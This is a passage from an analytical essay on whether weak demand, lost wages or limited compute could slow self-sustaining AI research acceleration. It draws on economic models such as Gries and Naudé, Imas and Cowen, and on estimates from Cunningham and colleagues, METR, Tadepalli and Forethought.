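That model has no AI, and its households are all the same. Gries and Naudé (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Income Distribution and Economic Growth*, split the population into ordinary workers, financial investors and the people who provide AI. Workers spend all their wages, while the other two groups save everything they earn. Those savings don't automatically become investment, because firms invest only to bring new products to market, and the number of products that succeed depends partly on how much people buy.

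If we ignore the cost of searching for goods, total income in this economy is

Y = I / (1 − c)

where I is investment and c is the share of income that goes to ordinary wages. This is the multiplier again. If wages are 60% of income, each dollar of investment supports $2.50 of total income. If AI reduces the wage share to 50%, the same dollar supports only $2. Investment would have to rise by a quarter just to keep income where it was.

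The result doesn't depend very much on the assumption that workers save nothing and owners spend nothing. If workers spend 90 cents of each dollar of wages and owners spend 40 cents of each dollar of profit, as in the earlier figures, the same change in the wage share reduces the income that a dollar of investment supports by 14% instead of 20%.

AI also raises the amount the economy can produce, which counteracts the loss of demand. If AI is advanced enough and firms can replace workers with it easily enough, the loss of demand outweighs the gain in capacity and growth slows, even though the technology has improved. According to the paper's abstract, growth slows "unambiguously" whenever replacing workers is easy, but in the derivation growth could go either way unless the AI is also advanced enough.

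In this model, firms put more of their workers and AI into marketing until everything sells, which leaves fewer to make things. The economy can stay below its potential forever without anyone in it realising. *The Race of Man and Machine* (Gries and Naudé, 2021) uses a similar model to criticise a well-known supply-side account by Acemoglu and Restrepo, in which automation destroys some jobs but also leads to new ones. If falling wages hold back growth, fewer of the new jobs will appear.

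The model has no government spending and no central bank, which makes it easier for a shortage of demand to last. A bigger limitation for studying AI research is that inventions arrive at a fixed rate set outside the model, so weak demand can't slow inventing and AI can't speed it up. Weak demand can still reduce the number of inventions that reach customers. In Benigno and Fornaro's model, research does respond to demand, but there is no AI, so neither model contains a research feedback loop that a slump could interrupt.

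The typical assumptions of the two traditions compare like this:

| | Supply-side models | Demand-side models |
|---|---|---|
| Money that people save | Becomes investment | Becomes investment only if firms expect buyers |
| Why firms add capacity | More machines produce more output | Sales are growing, or the market is large enough |
| Income moves from wages to profits | Saving rises and growth can speed up | Consumption falls and growth can slow down |
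| Unused capacity | None | Can last for years, or forever |
| What AI does to research | Can speed it up, even explosively | Usually left out |

The last row shows a serious gap in the demand-side argument. Even if these economists are right about saving and spending, they have not shown how weak demand would have to be to cancel out a self-sustaining speedup in research.

### Do AI companies behave like bakeries?

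The accelerator works best for a business with steady growth and no spare capacity. Armstrong once estimated an electricity company's investment over the following five years by extending the past trend in output and multiplying the increase by the equipment needed per unit of output. The company had used nearly the same method and got nearly the same answer. An operator of full data centres might well plan this way. But Armstrong thought the principle applied all of the time to only a few firms. It fails for a firm with idle equipment, and for a newcomer with a new product, which invests because it expects sales to rise from zero.

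The accelerator also requires sales to change before investment does. When Anthropic's servers couldn't keep up with demand in the spring of 2026, the company needed more chips before it could sell more. If revenue growth slows at such a company, the reason may be a late data centre. The company would then want more chips, while the accelerator would predict smaller orders. Revenue figures can't be used alone to tell whether growth slowed because of weak demand or a lack of computing capacity.

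The value of v can also fall, because better algorithms let the same chips serve more customers, so a company needs less equipment for each dollar of revenue. If v dropped from 2 to 1.6 in year 4 of the example, the company would need $280 billion of compute and would already own $300 billion. New investment would be zero instead of $50 billion. The progress that the research loop is meant to produce could therefore worsen a slump in chip orders, unless cheaper AI attracted enough extra use.

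That would leave the company with spare chips, which could go to research as in any other glut. An article in Mises Daily, published by the free-market Mises Institute, objects to the accelerator model in general because the model treats equipment as useful to only one industry. The objection is fairly strong for AI chips, though not for more specialized equipment such as a bakery's ovens.

More importantly, the laboratory chooses how much to spend on research compute, and no technical rule ties that amount to sales. If it keeps spending 27% of its revenue on research and development, as a rough reading of Anthropic's accounts suggests, its research budget in the example rises from about $40 billion in year 3 to $47 billion in year 4, even though new investment halves in year 4. A laboratory that rents its chips pays to use the existing stock, so its research depends more on the level of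 revenue than on revenue growth. The companies that build data centres and make chips are much more exposed to the accelerator effect.

### Replacing workers when sales are flat

A firm can buy AI to replace staff even if its own sales aren't growing. For example, a group of companies with constant sales might use AI to replace work that had cost them $100 billion a year in wages, paying half as much for the AI, and then replace another $100 billion worth in each of the next two years. AI revenue would be $50 billion, $100 billion and $150 billion in those three years. If suitable work were running out in the fourth year, so that AI replaced only another $50 billion worth, AI revenue would reach $175 billion.

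The revenue figures are the same as in the first example, but here the customers haven't sold any more items. An accelerator model based on the customers' sales would therefore predict no investment in AI, while one based on the AI company's own revenue would predict investment correctly, including the fall by half in year 4.

Replacing workers can therefore keep AI revenue growing for quite a while in a weak economy. The growth ends when AI has taken over all the work it can do, unless it becomes able to do more or its customers start to grow again. By year 4, the companies in the example are paying $350 billion less in wages and only $175 billion more for AI. Some of the people who lost those wages used to buy from these companies, and the collapse in demand that aleximas describes would begin with their lost spending.

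### Investing to win a race

A laboratory may also invest because it is afraid of losing to a rival. Say two laboratories each believe that whoever builds the best model will earn $100 billion in profit, and that they have even odds of winning. Each can justify spending up to $50 billion even if its sales didn't grow this year, in which case the accelerator model would predict no new investment.

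Demand still matters in a race because it determines how much the winner earns. If both laboratories come to expect that the winner will earn only $40 billion, the most each can justify spending falls to $20 billion. Racing makes them less sensitive to a year of weak demand, but they remain just as sensitive to evidence that the eventual market will be smaller.

Acemoglu and Linn's theory of drug research includes a race of this kind. The company with the best drug has the whole market until a rival makes a better one. In the simplest version, no company does research early for a market that will only become large later, because a rival would overtake it before then. Real drug companies start early and appear to respond to market changes 10 to 20 years ahead, partly because a drug takes 10 to 15 years to get from research to approval.

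AI laboratories can release a new model much sooner than that, and their rivals can catch up sooner too. If a lead lasts only a few months, the chance of a huge market in ten years is little reason to pay for research now, and investors should care a lot about sales in the next year or two. But a laboratory that expects its lead to grow, because its better AI will do better research, could reasonably spend far more than its current sales would support, if it could find the money.

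## The view that the research loop needs little outside money

A laboratory that can't raise more money still has the chips it is already paying for. On the third view, automated researchers could use those chips to improve algorithms fast enough that weak sales would matter little.

The way data centres are paid for makes this view more plausible. Owners pay most of the cost before a site opens, so an owner who has lost customers saves very little by switching off the chips. A laboratory that rents is in a weaker position because it must keep paying its lease, but even that takes less money than adding chips every year.

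Whether the research loop can run on little outside money depends on how strongly better AI speeds up AI research by itself, and on whether the research needs anything that a fixed set of chips can't provide.

### Skills that customers don't pay for

In most models, AI capability is one quantity, so better AI both does better research and earns more. Cunningham and colleagues split it in two. "Narrow" capabilities help improve algorithms, for example by making training code run faster, while "broad" capabilities raise economic output, for example by handling insurance claims. Only narrow capabilities feed back into research, so the condition for self-sustaining acceleration in algorithms doesn't include broad ones.

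Suppose a new model is 30% better at speeding up training runs but no better at processing insurance claims. An insurer has no reason to pay more for it, but research still speeds up at the laboratory that built it. In principle, AI research could accelerate for a long time while revenue stayed flat.

Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. They expect it mainly in work where a computer can check the answer, such as software, games and mathematics. They also call the split between narrow and broad a strong simplification. Coding is an example, since it is probably the most useful skill for automated AI research and customers already pay for it.

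For broad capabilities to accelerate too, each improvement in algorithms has to keep raising them by as much as before. But a 1% improvement in algorithms might raise broad capabilities by 0.5% at first and by only 0.1% later, for example because the laboratory has no good data on messier kinds of work. The laboratory would then have excellent internal research, but its products would hardly sell any better. So a narrow acceleration could continue despite weak sales, but its narrowness could also be one reason sales are weak.

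### How revenue adds to the loop

If customers do pay more for better AI, their money strengthens the research loop. Cunningham and colleagues have names for the three terms in their condition for self-sustaining acceleration:

core loop + indirect economic loop + direct economic loop > 1

The core loop is the software loop. Revenue pays for training compute and data in the indirect economic loop, and for research compute in the direct one.

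Each loop is a product of elasticities:

- core = a × c / β
- indirect = y × t
- direct = c × y × e / β

Here a measures how much discovery responds to AI capability, c how much capability responds to better algorithms, and y how much revenue responds to capability. Similarly, t measures how much capability responds to training compute and data, and e how much discovery responds to research compute. As before, β measures how quickly research gets harder.

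The following values are purely illustrative. Let a be 0.6 and let all the others be 0.5. The core loop is then 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.6, and each economic loop comes to 0.25. Customers could then become half as responsive to better AI, which would lower y to 0.25. Or a could be 1.05, with customers who don't respond at all:

| | Core | Indirect | Direct | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.10 |
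| Revenue responds half as strongly | 0.6 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.85 |
| Stronger core loop, no revenue response | 1.05 | 0 | 0 | 1.05 |

In the middle row, AI still improves but the acceleration ends. The last row is the third view in its pure form. At the opposite extreme, the indirect loop alone would be above 1, and revenue could keep AI accelerating by paying for more training compute and data, even without better algorithms.

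Nobody has a good estimate of y, but for the economy as a whole it looks small so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years. AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than you would expect from those answers.

### A smaller budget and a weaker response

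If one laboratory spends 60% of its revenue on compute and an otherwise identical one spends 30%, the second has half as much compute at any given level of revenue, and its research is slower. But a 10% rise in revenue raises compute by 10% at both. The condition contains only percentage responses, so the investment share does not affect whether it holds. If the first laboratory's progress keeps accelerating, the second's does too, but later.

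The acceleration can end if investment responds less and less as revenue grows. Suppose revenue rises by 10% but nervous investors allow compute to rise by only 5%. Both economic loops are then half as strong, and the sum in the example drops to 0.85 even though customer demand has not weakened. By contrast, a permanently lower but constant share of investment only delays growth.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches a similar result with a different model. Its "reproduction number" compares how much an improvement helps later research with how quickly research gets harder. If the number is above 1, small gains grow from one generation of AI to the next. More money or compute speeds everything up but doesn't move the number across 1. A rich laboratory can therefore make rapid progress below the threshold, and one that has just crossed it may look ordinary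 for a while.

Burtsev also shows that a group of laboratories can be above the threshold even if none of them would be alone. For example, if two laboratories each get 0.6 from their own improvements and 0.5 from copying the other's, together they reach 1.1. If one runs out of money and closes, the other falls to 0.6. Even if the remaining laboratory takes over the failed one's customers and chips, as in the earlier example of a laboratory shortfall, it loses a source of ideas unless it hires the people who had them.

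The distinction between delaying the loop and ending it depends on the elasticities staying the same when the budget is small. If automated researchers are nearly useless without chips for experiments, a small budget would also lower *a* and so weaken the core loop.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the core loop from existing data. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. Gaining one point takes roughly 15% more training compute or algorithms about 15% more efficient. Based on past growth rates, they also assumed that 15% more research effort eventually yields about 15% better algorithms. So a one-point improvement has to raise research productivity by at least 15% to produce the next one.

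The actual figure seems to be lower than 15% per point. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. The gain from AI was not clearly above zero in February 2025, so their reported gain works out at about 9% for each of the 16 points gained since then. At 15% per point, they would have become about 11 times as productive.

Dividing 9% by 15% gives a core loop of about 0.6, the same as in the invented example. If that is right, automated research can't yet sustain an acceleration on its own, and whether one happens could depend on how revenue responds.

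The 9% figure is very rough and could be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and because people find it hard to judge such gains accurately. Labour is also only one input to research. If it accounts for a third of the cost, a fourfold gain in labour productivity raises total research effort by about 60%. That is only 3% per point, which implies a core loop of about 0.2.

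But 9% is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last 8 of those 16 points, the recent figure would be about 17%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues say the return has been rising and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Later evidence supports a rise. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that scores on Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including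 models from all developers gave 1.4.

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

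These findings favor the third view but don't test it. Anthropic's compute kept growing while METR was measuring, and the doubled pace may depend on that growth. Laboratories have also been running AI researchers on much more compute, which speeds up research but isn't self-sustaining if someone has to keep adding more. And the estimate covers well-specified tasks, where a narrow acceleration would appear first.

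AI is still some way from doing the research without people. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic estimates Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026. "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), puts the share below 1% in February. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously, but it was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it.

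Anthropic got these figures by sorting about 15,000 tasks into 378 detailed categories and having Claude rate how far AI had automated each one. The ratings are not independent, because a company's model was grading its own contribution. Still, the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is probably too large for generous grading alone to explain.

Human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more of it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A laboratory can't remove this bottleneck just by running Claude on its existing chips.

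### Experiments need chips

Better algorithms may let a laboratory run a hundred times as many automated researchers, but those researchers all have to share the same chips for their experiments. Whether this stops the loop depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. A careful researcher may need only a few small tests instead of a large training run, but still has to test the idea at some point.

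The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. More labour can make up for a lack of compute if σ is above 1, but if σ is below 1, the lack of compute eventually limits progress. In that case, a software-only explosion is possible only if discoveries make further discoveries so much easier that a fixed team of humans could have caused one too. Whitfill and Wu (2025) find this condition fairly implausible in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

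Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond by buying a lot more compute per researcher, compute and researchers are probably good substitutes.

On this basis, the estimate of σ was 2.58. But the largest models also grew, so a realistic experiment needed more compute. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments near the size of the largest models, instead of raw compute, the estimate dropped to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

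If labour and compute have equal weight and a laboratory gets a hundred times as much labour on the same chips, its effective research effort rises about 35-fold when σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, is 2.58, but not at all when σ is zero.

Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Together they rest on 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu had little data on research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. They admit that the second estimate could be badly wrong if this ratio changed a lot, because the assumption implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. The first estimate uses better data but ignores the growing size of experiments, which seems like a serious omission. The data can't show whether the core loop would keep going with a fixed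 number of chips.

In Anthropic's scenario for full recursive self-improvement, compute is the only limit on the pace of progress, The Decoder reports. Demand for compute inside laboratories is also growing quickly. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has been doubling roughly every month, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. At that rate, it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. A fixed stock of chips could not support that growth for long, even if a laboratory moved compute from customers to research.

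### More researchers or better ones

The simplest models of automated research multiply the number of researchers by their productivity. This implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, considers that implausible and treats capability and efficiency as separate kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work a chip delivers on those tasks.

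On a fixed number of chips, an explosion requires gains in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, research runs into the Baumol effect, because AI has to wait for people to do the tasks it can't. If only capability improves, AI can do more tasks, but the same chips have to cover all of them, so each task gets less computing power. Each time cumulative research doubles, efficiency has to more than double, and the limit that human-only tasks place on research has to rise to more than twice its previous level.

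Tadepalli estimates the return on efficiency by dividing efficiency's growth rate by the growth rate of research staff. The cost of running AI at a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while staff numbers have grown about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the two growth rates is 1.07, just above the threshold of 1, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

The return on capability looks stronger. METR measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete with 50% success, based on how long they take a skilled person. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needed humans, and credits a little under half of the trend to better software. The resulting return on capability is 3.45, though the interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22.

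Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. That share depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, so it isn't the probability of an explosion. Most of the uncertainty is about efficiency. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

This result can be consistent with the core loop of 0.6 from Cunningham and colleagues, because the two calculations concern different stages. Cunningham and colleagues ask how much today's AI helps today's researchers, while Tadepalli asks what happens as AI approaches doing all of the research. The loop could easily be too weak to run without much outside money now and become strong enough later. In that case, laboratories depend most on outside money while AI still can't do most of the research, and a fall in sales would do more harm then than later.

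Tadepalli leaves experimental compute out of the model, which makes a software-only explosion look easier than it may be. Training compute poses a similar problem, because some algorithms only help in large models. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of training compute and algorithm quality. If both start at 10, capability is 100. Doubling algorithm quality alone leaves it at 100, while doubling both raises it to 400.

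Real algorithms may not be far from this. One study that Tadepalli cites accounts for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Only a factor of about 2.6, or roughly 9% a year, didn't depend on scale. Replacing Tadepalli's figure with this rate would give a return on efficiency of about 0.1, far too low for an explosion.

However, the past may be a poor guide here. Laboratories were buying more compute every year, so they had good reason to look for algorithms that worked well at scale. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a laboratory with a fixed set of chips would instead look for algorithms that work well without more compute, as academic researchers with small budgets already do. Nobody knows how many such algorithms exist. If there are few, better algorithms are useful only with more chips, somebody has to pay for those chips, and the third view largely fails.

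### Limits that more money can't remove

Some obstacles would slow the loop even if sales were strong. One is that some experiments have to happen one after another. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory. No number of engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find an improvement, build it, test it and then start again. More chips allow more AI experiments at once, but they don't shorten such a sequence.

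A million automated researchers also have to avoid doing the same work. Unlike a second robot factory, a second team that discovers the same algorithm adds no new output. AI systems should be easier to coordinate than people, but Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain, not an unlimited one. The pace of progress then depends on how quickly laboratories get better at using many researchers at once. If they improve as fast as the number of researchers grows, the explosion goes ahead as the usual models predict. If they improve somewhat more slowly, it takes longer, and if they improve more slowly still, automation may raise the growth rate only once.

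Experiments could measure this. Trammell suggests, for instance, giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time. In a related METR test, described by Cunningham and colleagues, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. People cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, and spending on them kept producing gains for much longer. The AI curve comes from a single run, so it is weak evidence, but it doesn't look like research that accelerates on its own once the chips are running.

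Even a real acceleration may be brief. Suppose a training run has two parts that each cost $1 million, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that part's cost by 99% reduces the total from $2 million to $1.01 million, and further improvements to it can save at most another $10,000. Cunningham and colleagues expect such spurts because AI will be better at some parts of the work than others.

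For these reasons, a slowdown in AI research wouldn't by itself show that demand was too weak. It might coincide with poor sales without being caused by them.

### What customers supply besides money

Customers also give laboratories problems to solve. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI gets good at what it can practise, and that most jobs give it nothing to practise on. The internet has a vast amount of working code, but for most other work it mainly has descriptions and advice. Training AI on those is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. A far more efficient learning algorithm wouldn't help, because the relevant data often doesn't exist.

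Reed argues that simulations can't easily fill the gap either. Automated researchers couldn't tell whether AI was really improving at a job they had never seen done. Even in coding, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a common test. Some information, such as what buyers will want, doesn't exist until somebody tries to sell them something. An isolated laboratory would end up with AI that kept improving on the laboratory's own tests but improved little at anything else.

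A laboratory can sell a lot of AI and still get little training data from it, though, because many business customers buy on the condition that the laboratory never trains on their data. It could also get a lot of data from a product it gives away.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) answers this kind of objection by distinguishing a trained model from the method used to train it. A program trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning method can train a program to master either game. Researchers developed the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, for text, but it also works for images and sound. Forethought expects automated researchers to find a method that learns from as few examples as a person needs. They could develop it on some computer-based tasks, then test it on very different ones.

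AI research is also the one job that a laboratory can observe without customers. If AI is bad at some part of it, the laboratory can see what goes wrong and build training material for that part. So Reed's argument is much stronger against the prediction that AI will suddenly be able to do every job than against the prediction that AI research alone will speed up.

Forethought expects two problems to cause delays. Laboratories have so far relied on human experts to improve their data, which won't work once AI is better than those experts. AI also learned existing techniques from millions of human-written explanations, which won't exist for newly invented ones. These problems should make every step harder by a similar amount, so progress would be slower but still accelerate. For example, if successive steps would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months, and each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and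 4.5 months. Forethought would be surprised if the delays more than doubled the total time.

That reply works only if the handicap is about the same at every step, which is a guess. Forethought also concedes that a lack of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research in the first place, and it considers compute a more serious threat than data. If algorithms improve only half as fast when training compute stops growing, the returns to research are halved, which could very plausibly prevent an explosion. Halving Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 would put it well below 1.

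Getting data without customers would also cost money. Forethought imagines a thousand people in each job recording their work for four months, which would give AI about 300 years of experience per job. At an assumed $60,000 a year per person, that is $20 million per job, or $20 billion for a thousand jobs. Forethought suggests that laboratories could pay companies for their data with shares. This would require no current revenue, but the companies would have to believe the shares would be worth something.

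## Would lost wages shrink the market that pays for AI?

Many of the businesses that buy AI sell their own products to people who live on wages. If AI takes those people's jobs, the businesses could lose the sales that pay for the AI. The full argument goes like this:

1. AI replaces workers faster than they can find other work.
2. The labour share falls, so more of the economy's income goes to owners.
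3. Owners spend less of each extra dollar than workers did.
4. Total spending falls.
5. Firms with falling sales cut their investment.
6. AI companies earn less and have less to spend on research.

Economists mostly argue about whether total spending would fall. For AI research, it matters more whether AI companies would lose revenue if it did.

### An island with too many coconuts

The economist Alex Imas explains the argument by imagining an island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. The workers spend everything they earn. Each owner eats 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day and doesn't want any more.

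First, someone invents nets that catch fish by themselves. The fishers switch to picking coconuts, fish gets cheaper, and the workers may end up better off. Then someone invents a machine that picks coconuts. The workers have no other job to go to, so they earn nothing and buy nothing. The machines could produce 10,000 fish and coconuts a day, but the owners still want only 200 in total, so most of the machines stand idle.

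Imas also has a version with numbers, in which some wages survive. Workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20. Wages start at 60% of income, so the economy as a whole spends this much of each extra dollar:

0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.62

People also buy 38 units of goods whatever their income. There is no investment yet, so output equals consumption:

output = 38 / (1 − 0.62) = 100

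AI then cuts the labour share to 5% and prices by 30%. Because people already have nearly enough of most things, lower prices raise the fixed part of consumption only from 38 to 40. The economy now spends 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.235 of each extra dollar, and output drops to 40 / (1 − 0.235), or about 52. The economy has shrunk by almost half, although it could produce far more than before.

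The result depends on how much more people buy when prices fall. If they kept spending the same number of dollars on the fixed part, a 30% price cut would raise it to about 54 units. The same formula then gives these levels of output:

| Labour share after automation | Fixed part rises to 40 | Fixed part rises to 54 | Fixed part doubles to 76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 105 | 142 | 200 |
| 50% | 89 | 120 | 169 |
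| 30% | 68 | 92 | 129 |
| 5% | 52 | 71 | 99 |

With Imas's figure of 40, the economy shrinks once the labour share falls below about 57%. With 54, it shrinks only once the share falls below 37%, but a labour share of 5% still causes a deep slump. So the result comes partly from people having enough of everything and partly from owners not spending 80 cents of each extra dollar, which disappear from this version of the model.

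### Where the unspent money goes

In practice, people put their savings into banks, bonds and shares, and firms may use that money to build things. Imas therefore adds investment, which starts at 15% of output. If output is 100, households would buy less than half of it after the labour share collapses, so firms would have to invest more than 50 to keep output at that level.

If interest rates can't fall far enough to bring that about, as in a stagnation trap, output settles at about 37. That is lower than the 52 in the version without investment, because firms with weak sales cut investment from 15 to less than 6. The capital stock shrinks in about the same proportion.

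Imas doesn't expect any of this to happen. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said the economy would shrink only if rich people's wants had a hard limit and their savings never became investment. Patel thought it would be crazy for people to stop investing just when AI could do almost anything. That seems right as long as investors expect someone to pay for what the AI does.

A smaller fall in the labour share can still reduce output. In a numerical example from Fornaro and Wolf, AI raises owners' share of income from 40% to 43% and the economy's potential output by 10%. But if the central bank leaves the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) unchanged, actual output eventually falls by about 7%. Investment ends up where it started because weak sales exactly cancel the extra incentive to automate.

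So a slump may only prevent investment from rising, without reducing it. Compute for AI research would then still grow, but more slowly.

### How much more could people want?

Light is the standard example of a want that people can satisfy. According to Imas, its price fell by a factor of 40,000 between 1800 and the 1990s, but people didn't buy 40,000 times as much. A reader of the essay replied that light use per person had still risen about 13,000-fold. If that figure is right, spending on light per person fell by about two thirds, and people spent the savings on other things they wanted.

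Philip Trammell, who took part in the interview with Patel, compared today's economists to one in Mongolia centuries ago, who might not have foreseen that people would invent new things to buy. That economist might have expected people to get all the horses, yogurt and yurts they could use, and then spend the rest of their money on singers. Imas gives air conditioning, foreign travel and video games as more recent examples of new purchases, and suggests AI could add life extension.

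A hard limit on how much people want in total therefore seems very unlikely. But people without an income can't buy new products, however much they want them. After a collapse in wages, the owners would have to keep finding new things to buy, and there are far fewer owners than workers.

### Falling prices

In the Marginal Revolution post *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?*, the economist Tyler Cowen answers no. His main argument is Say's law, the idea that producing goods generates enough income to buy them. He reasons that if AI companies' owners are making billions from a huge supply of new goods, someone must be buying those goods, so prices must be low enough for most people to afford a lot of them.

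Falling prices also make savings worth more. If prices halve, $10,000 in the bank buys twice as much, and its owner may spend more (a Pigou effect). Cowen adds that the central bank could still stimulate spending, and that a liquidity trap, in which low interest rates fail to raise spending, requires miserable investment prospects. Such prospects seem unlikely during an AI boom.

This is a good argument against a permanent collapse, but it is weaker for the transition. Falling prices help people with savings and hurt people with debts. Someone who earns $100,000 a year and has a $300,000 mortgage owes three years' pay. If wages and prices both halve, groceries are as affordable as before, but the mortgage is six years' pay. Some prices would also fall less than others, since AI still needs energy, land and raw materials.

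We also can't tell from Say's law who the buyers will be. If a few rich people and their companies buy most of what AI produces, total spending can hold up while most households get poorer.

### A slump in which AI sells well

The best-known version of the collapse is CitriniResearch's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), written as a memo to investors from June 2028. The memo is explicitly a scenario, not a prediction. In it, American unemployment is 10.2%, share prices are 38% below their peak, and the labour share has fallen from 56% in 2024 to 46%.

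In the scenario, companies replace office workers with AI and spend part of the savings on more AI, which lets them replace more workers. A product manager who earned $180,000 now earns $45,000 driving for Uber, and competition from people like her pushes down other drivers' pay. Because the top tenth of earners account for more than half of consumer spending, a 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts spending on non-essentials by 3% to 4%. Software companies then default on their loans, and investors start to worry about mortgages.

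The memo calls the result "Ghost GDP", meaning output that appears in the statistics but never circulates through the economy. The term is misleading, since GDP counts output that somebody has bought or that a firm has added to its inventory. The scenario instead changes who gets the money.

AI companies prosper in this slump. CitriniResearch gives the example of a company that cuts its annual spending on staff from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. Its total costs fall by $15 million, but its AI budget quadruples. Chip makers report record sales, and the largest cloud companies are still spending $150 billion to $200 billion a quarter on data centres.

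So in the best-known story about AI destroying demand, AI research would have plenty of money. AI revenue is total spending multiplied by the share that goes to AI. If total spending halved, as in Imas's example, AI revenue would still rise as long as AI's share more than doubled. That share would probably grow by much more if AI had taken over nearly all the work.

However, CitriniResearch also writes that an AI agent costing $200 a month can do the work of the $180,000 product manager. That is $2,400 a year, or a little over 1% of the salary. In the other example, AI companies receive half of what the company saves on wages. The same $30 million cut in payroll would bring them $15 million at that rate, but only $400,000 at the rate in the product manager example.

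Lost wages are therefore most dangerous to AI companies if competition makes AI very cheap. Households would lose a lot of income, while AI companies would gain little revenue to offset any spending cuts by their customers. Much of the money that had gone to wages would go to the businesses that use AI, or to their customers through lower prices.

Replacing workers can keep AI revenue growing only until AI has taken over the work it can do. When wages fall, a laboratory that depends on household subscriptions would probably lose revenue earlier than one that sells to employers.

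### Can data centres replace shoppers?

Spending on data centres can make up for some of what households no longer buy, as it does at first in Fornaro and Wolf's example. If the central bank keeps everyone employed, investment in automation initially pushes interest rates up, whereas weak demand would push them down. Weak consumption becomes the problem after the investment boom has faded.

In Imas's extreme case, spending on data centres would have to raise investment from 15% of output to more than 50%. Even the 24% of world output that the planner in GATE wanted to put into AI would cover only about 60% of that increase.

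A rough calculation suggests how long companies could keep building data centres if households never bought anything made with AI. Suppose companies build $1 trillion worth of data centres every year, and each dollar spent has to bring in 24 cents a year for five years. The 24 cents is Epoch AI's cost figure for servers and networking. Without household spending, the only money available to pay the data centres' owners would be the $1 trillion that companies spend each year on building more of them.

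| Year | Equipment already in use ($ trillion) | Revenue it needs ($ trillion) | New construction ($ trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.24 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.48 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.72 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.96 | 1 |
| 6 | 5 | 1.20 | 1 |

This works for five years and fails in the sixth. It could continue if construction grew by about 6.5% a year, because each year's spending would then cover the payments on everything built before. That is the most favourable case, since it assumes all the construction money comes back to the owners as payment for AI services. If some of it goes to copper mines or landowners and doesn't come back, construction would have to grow faster.

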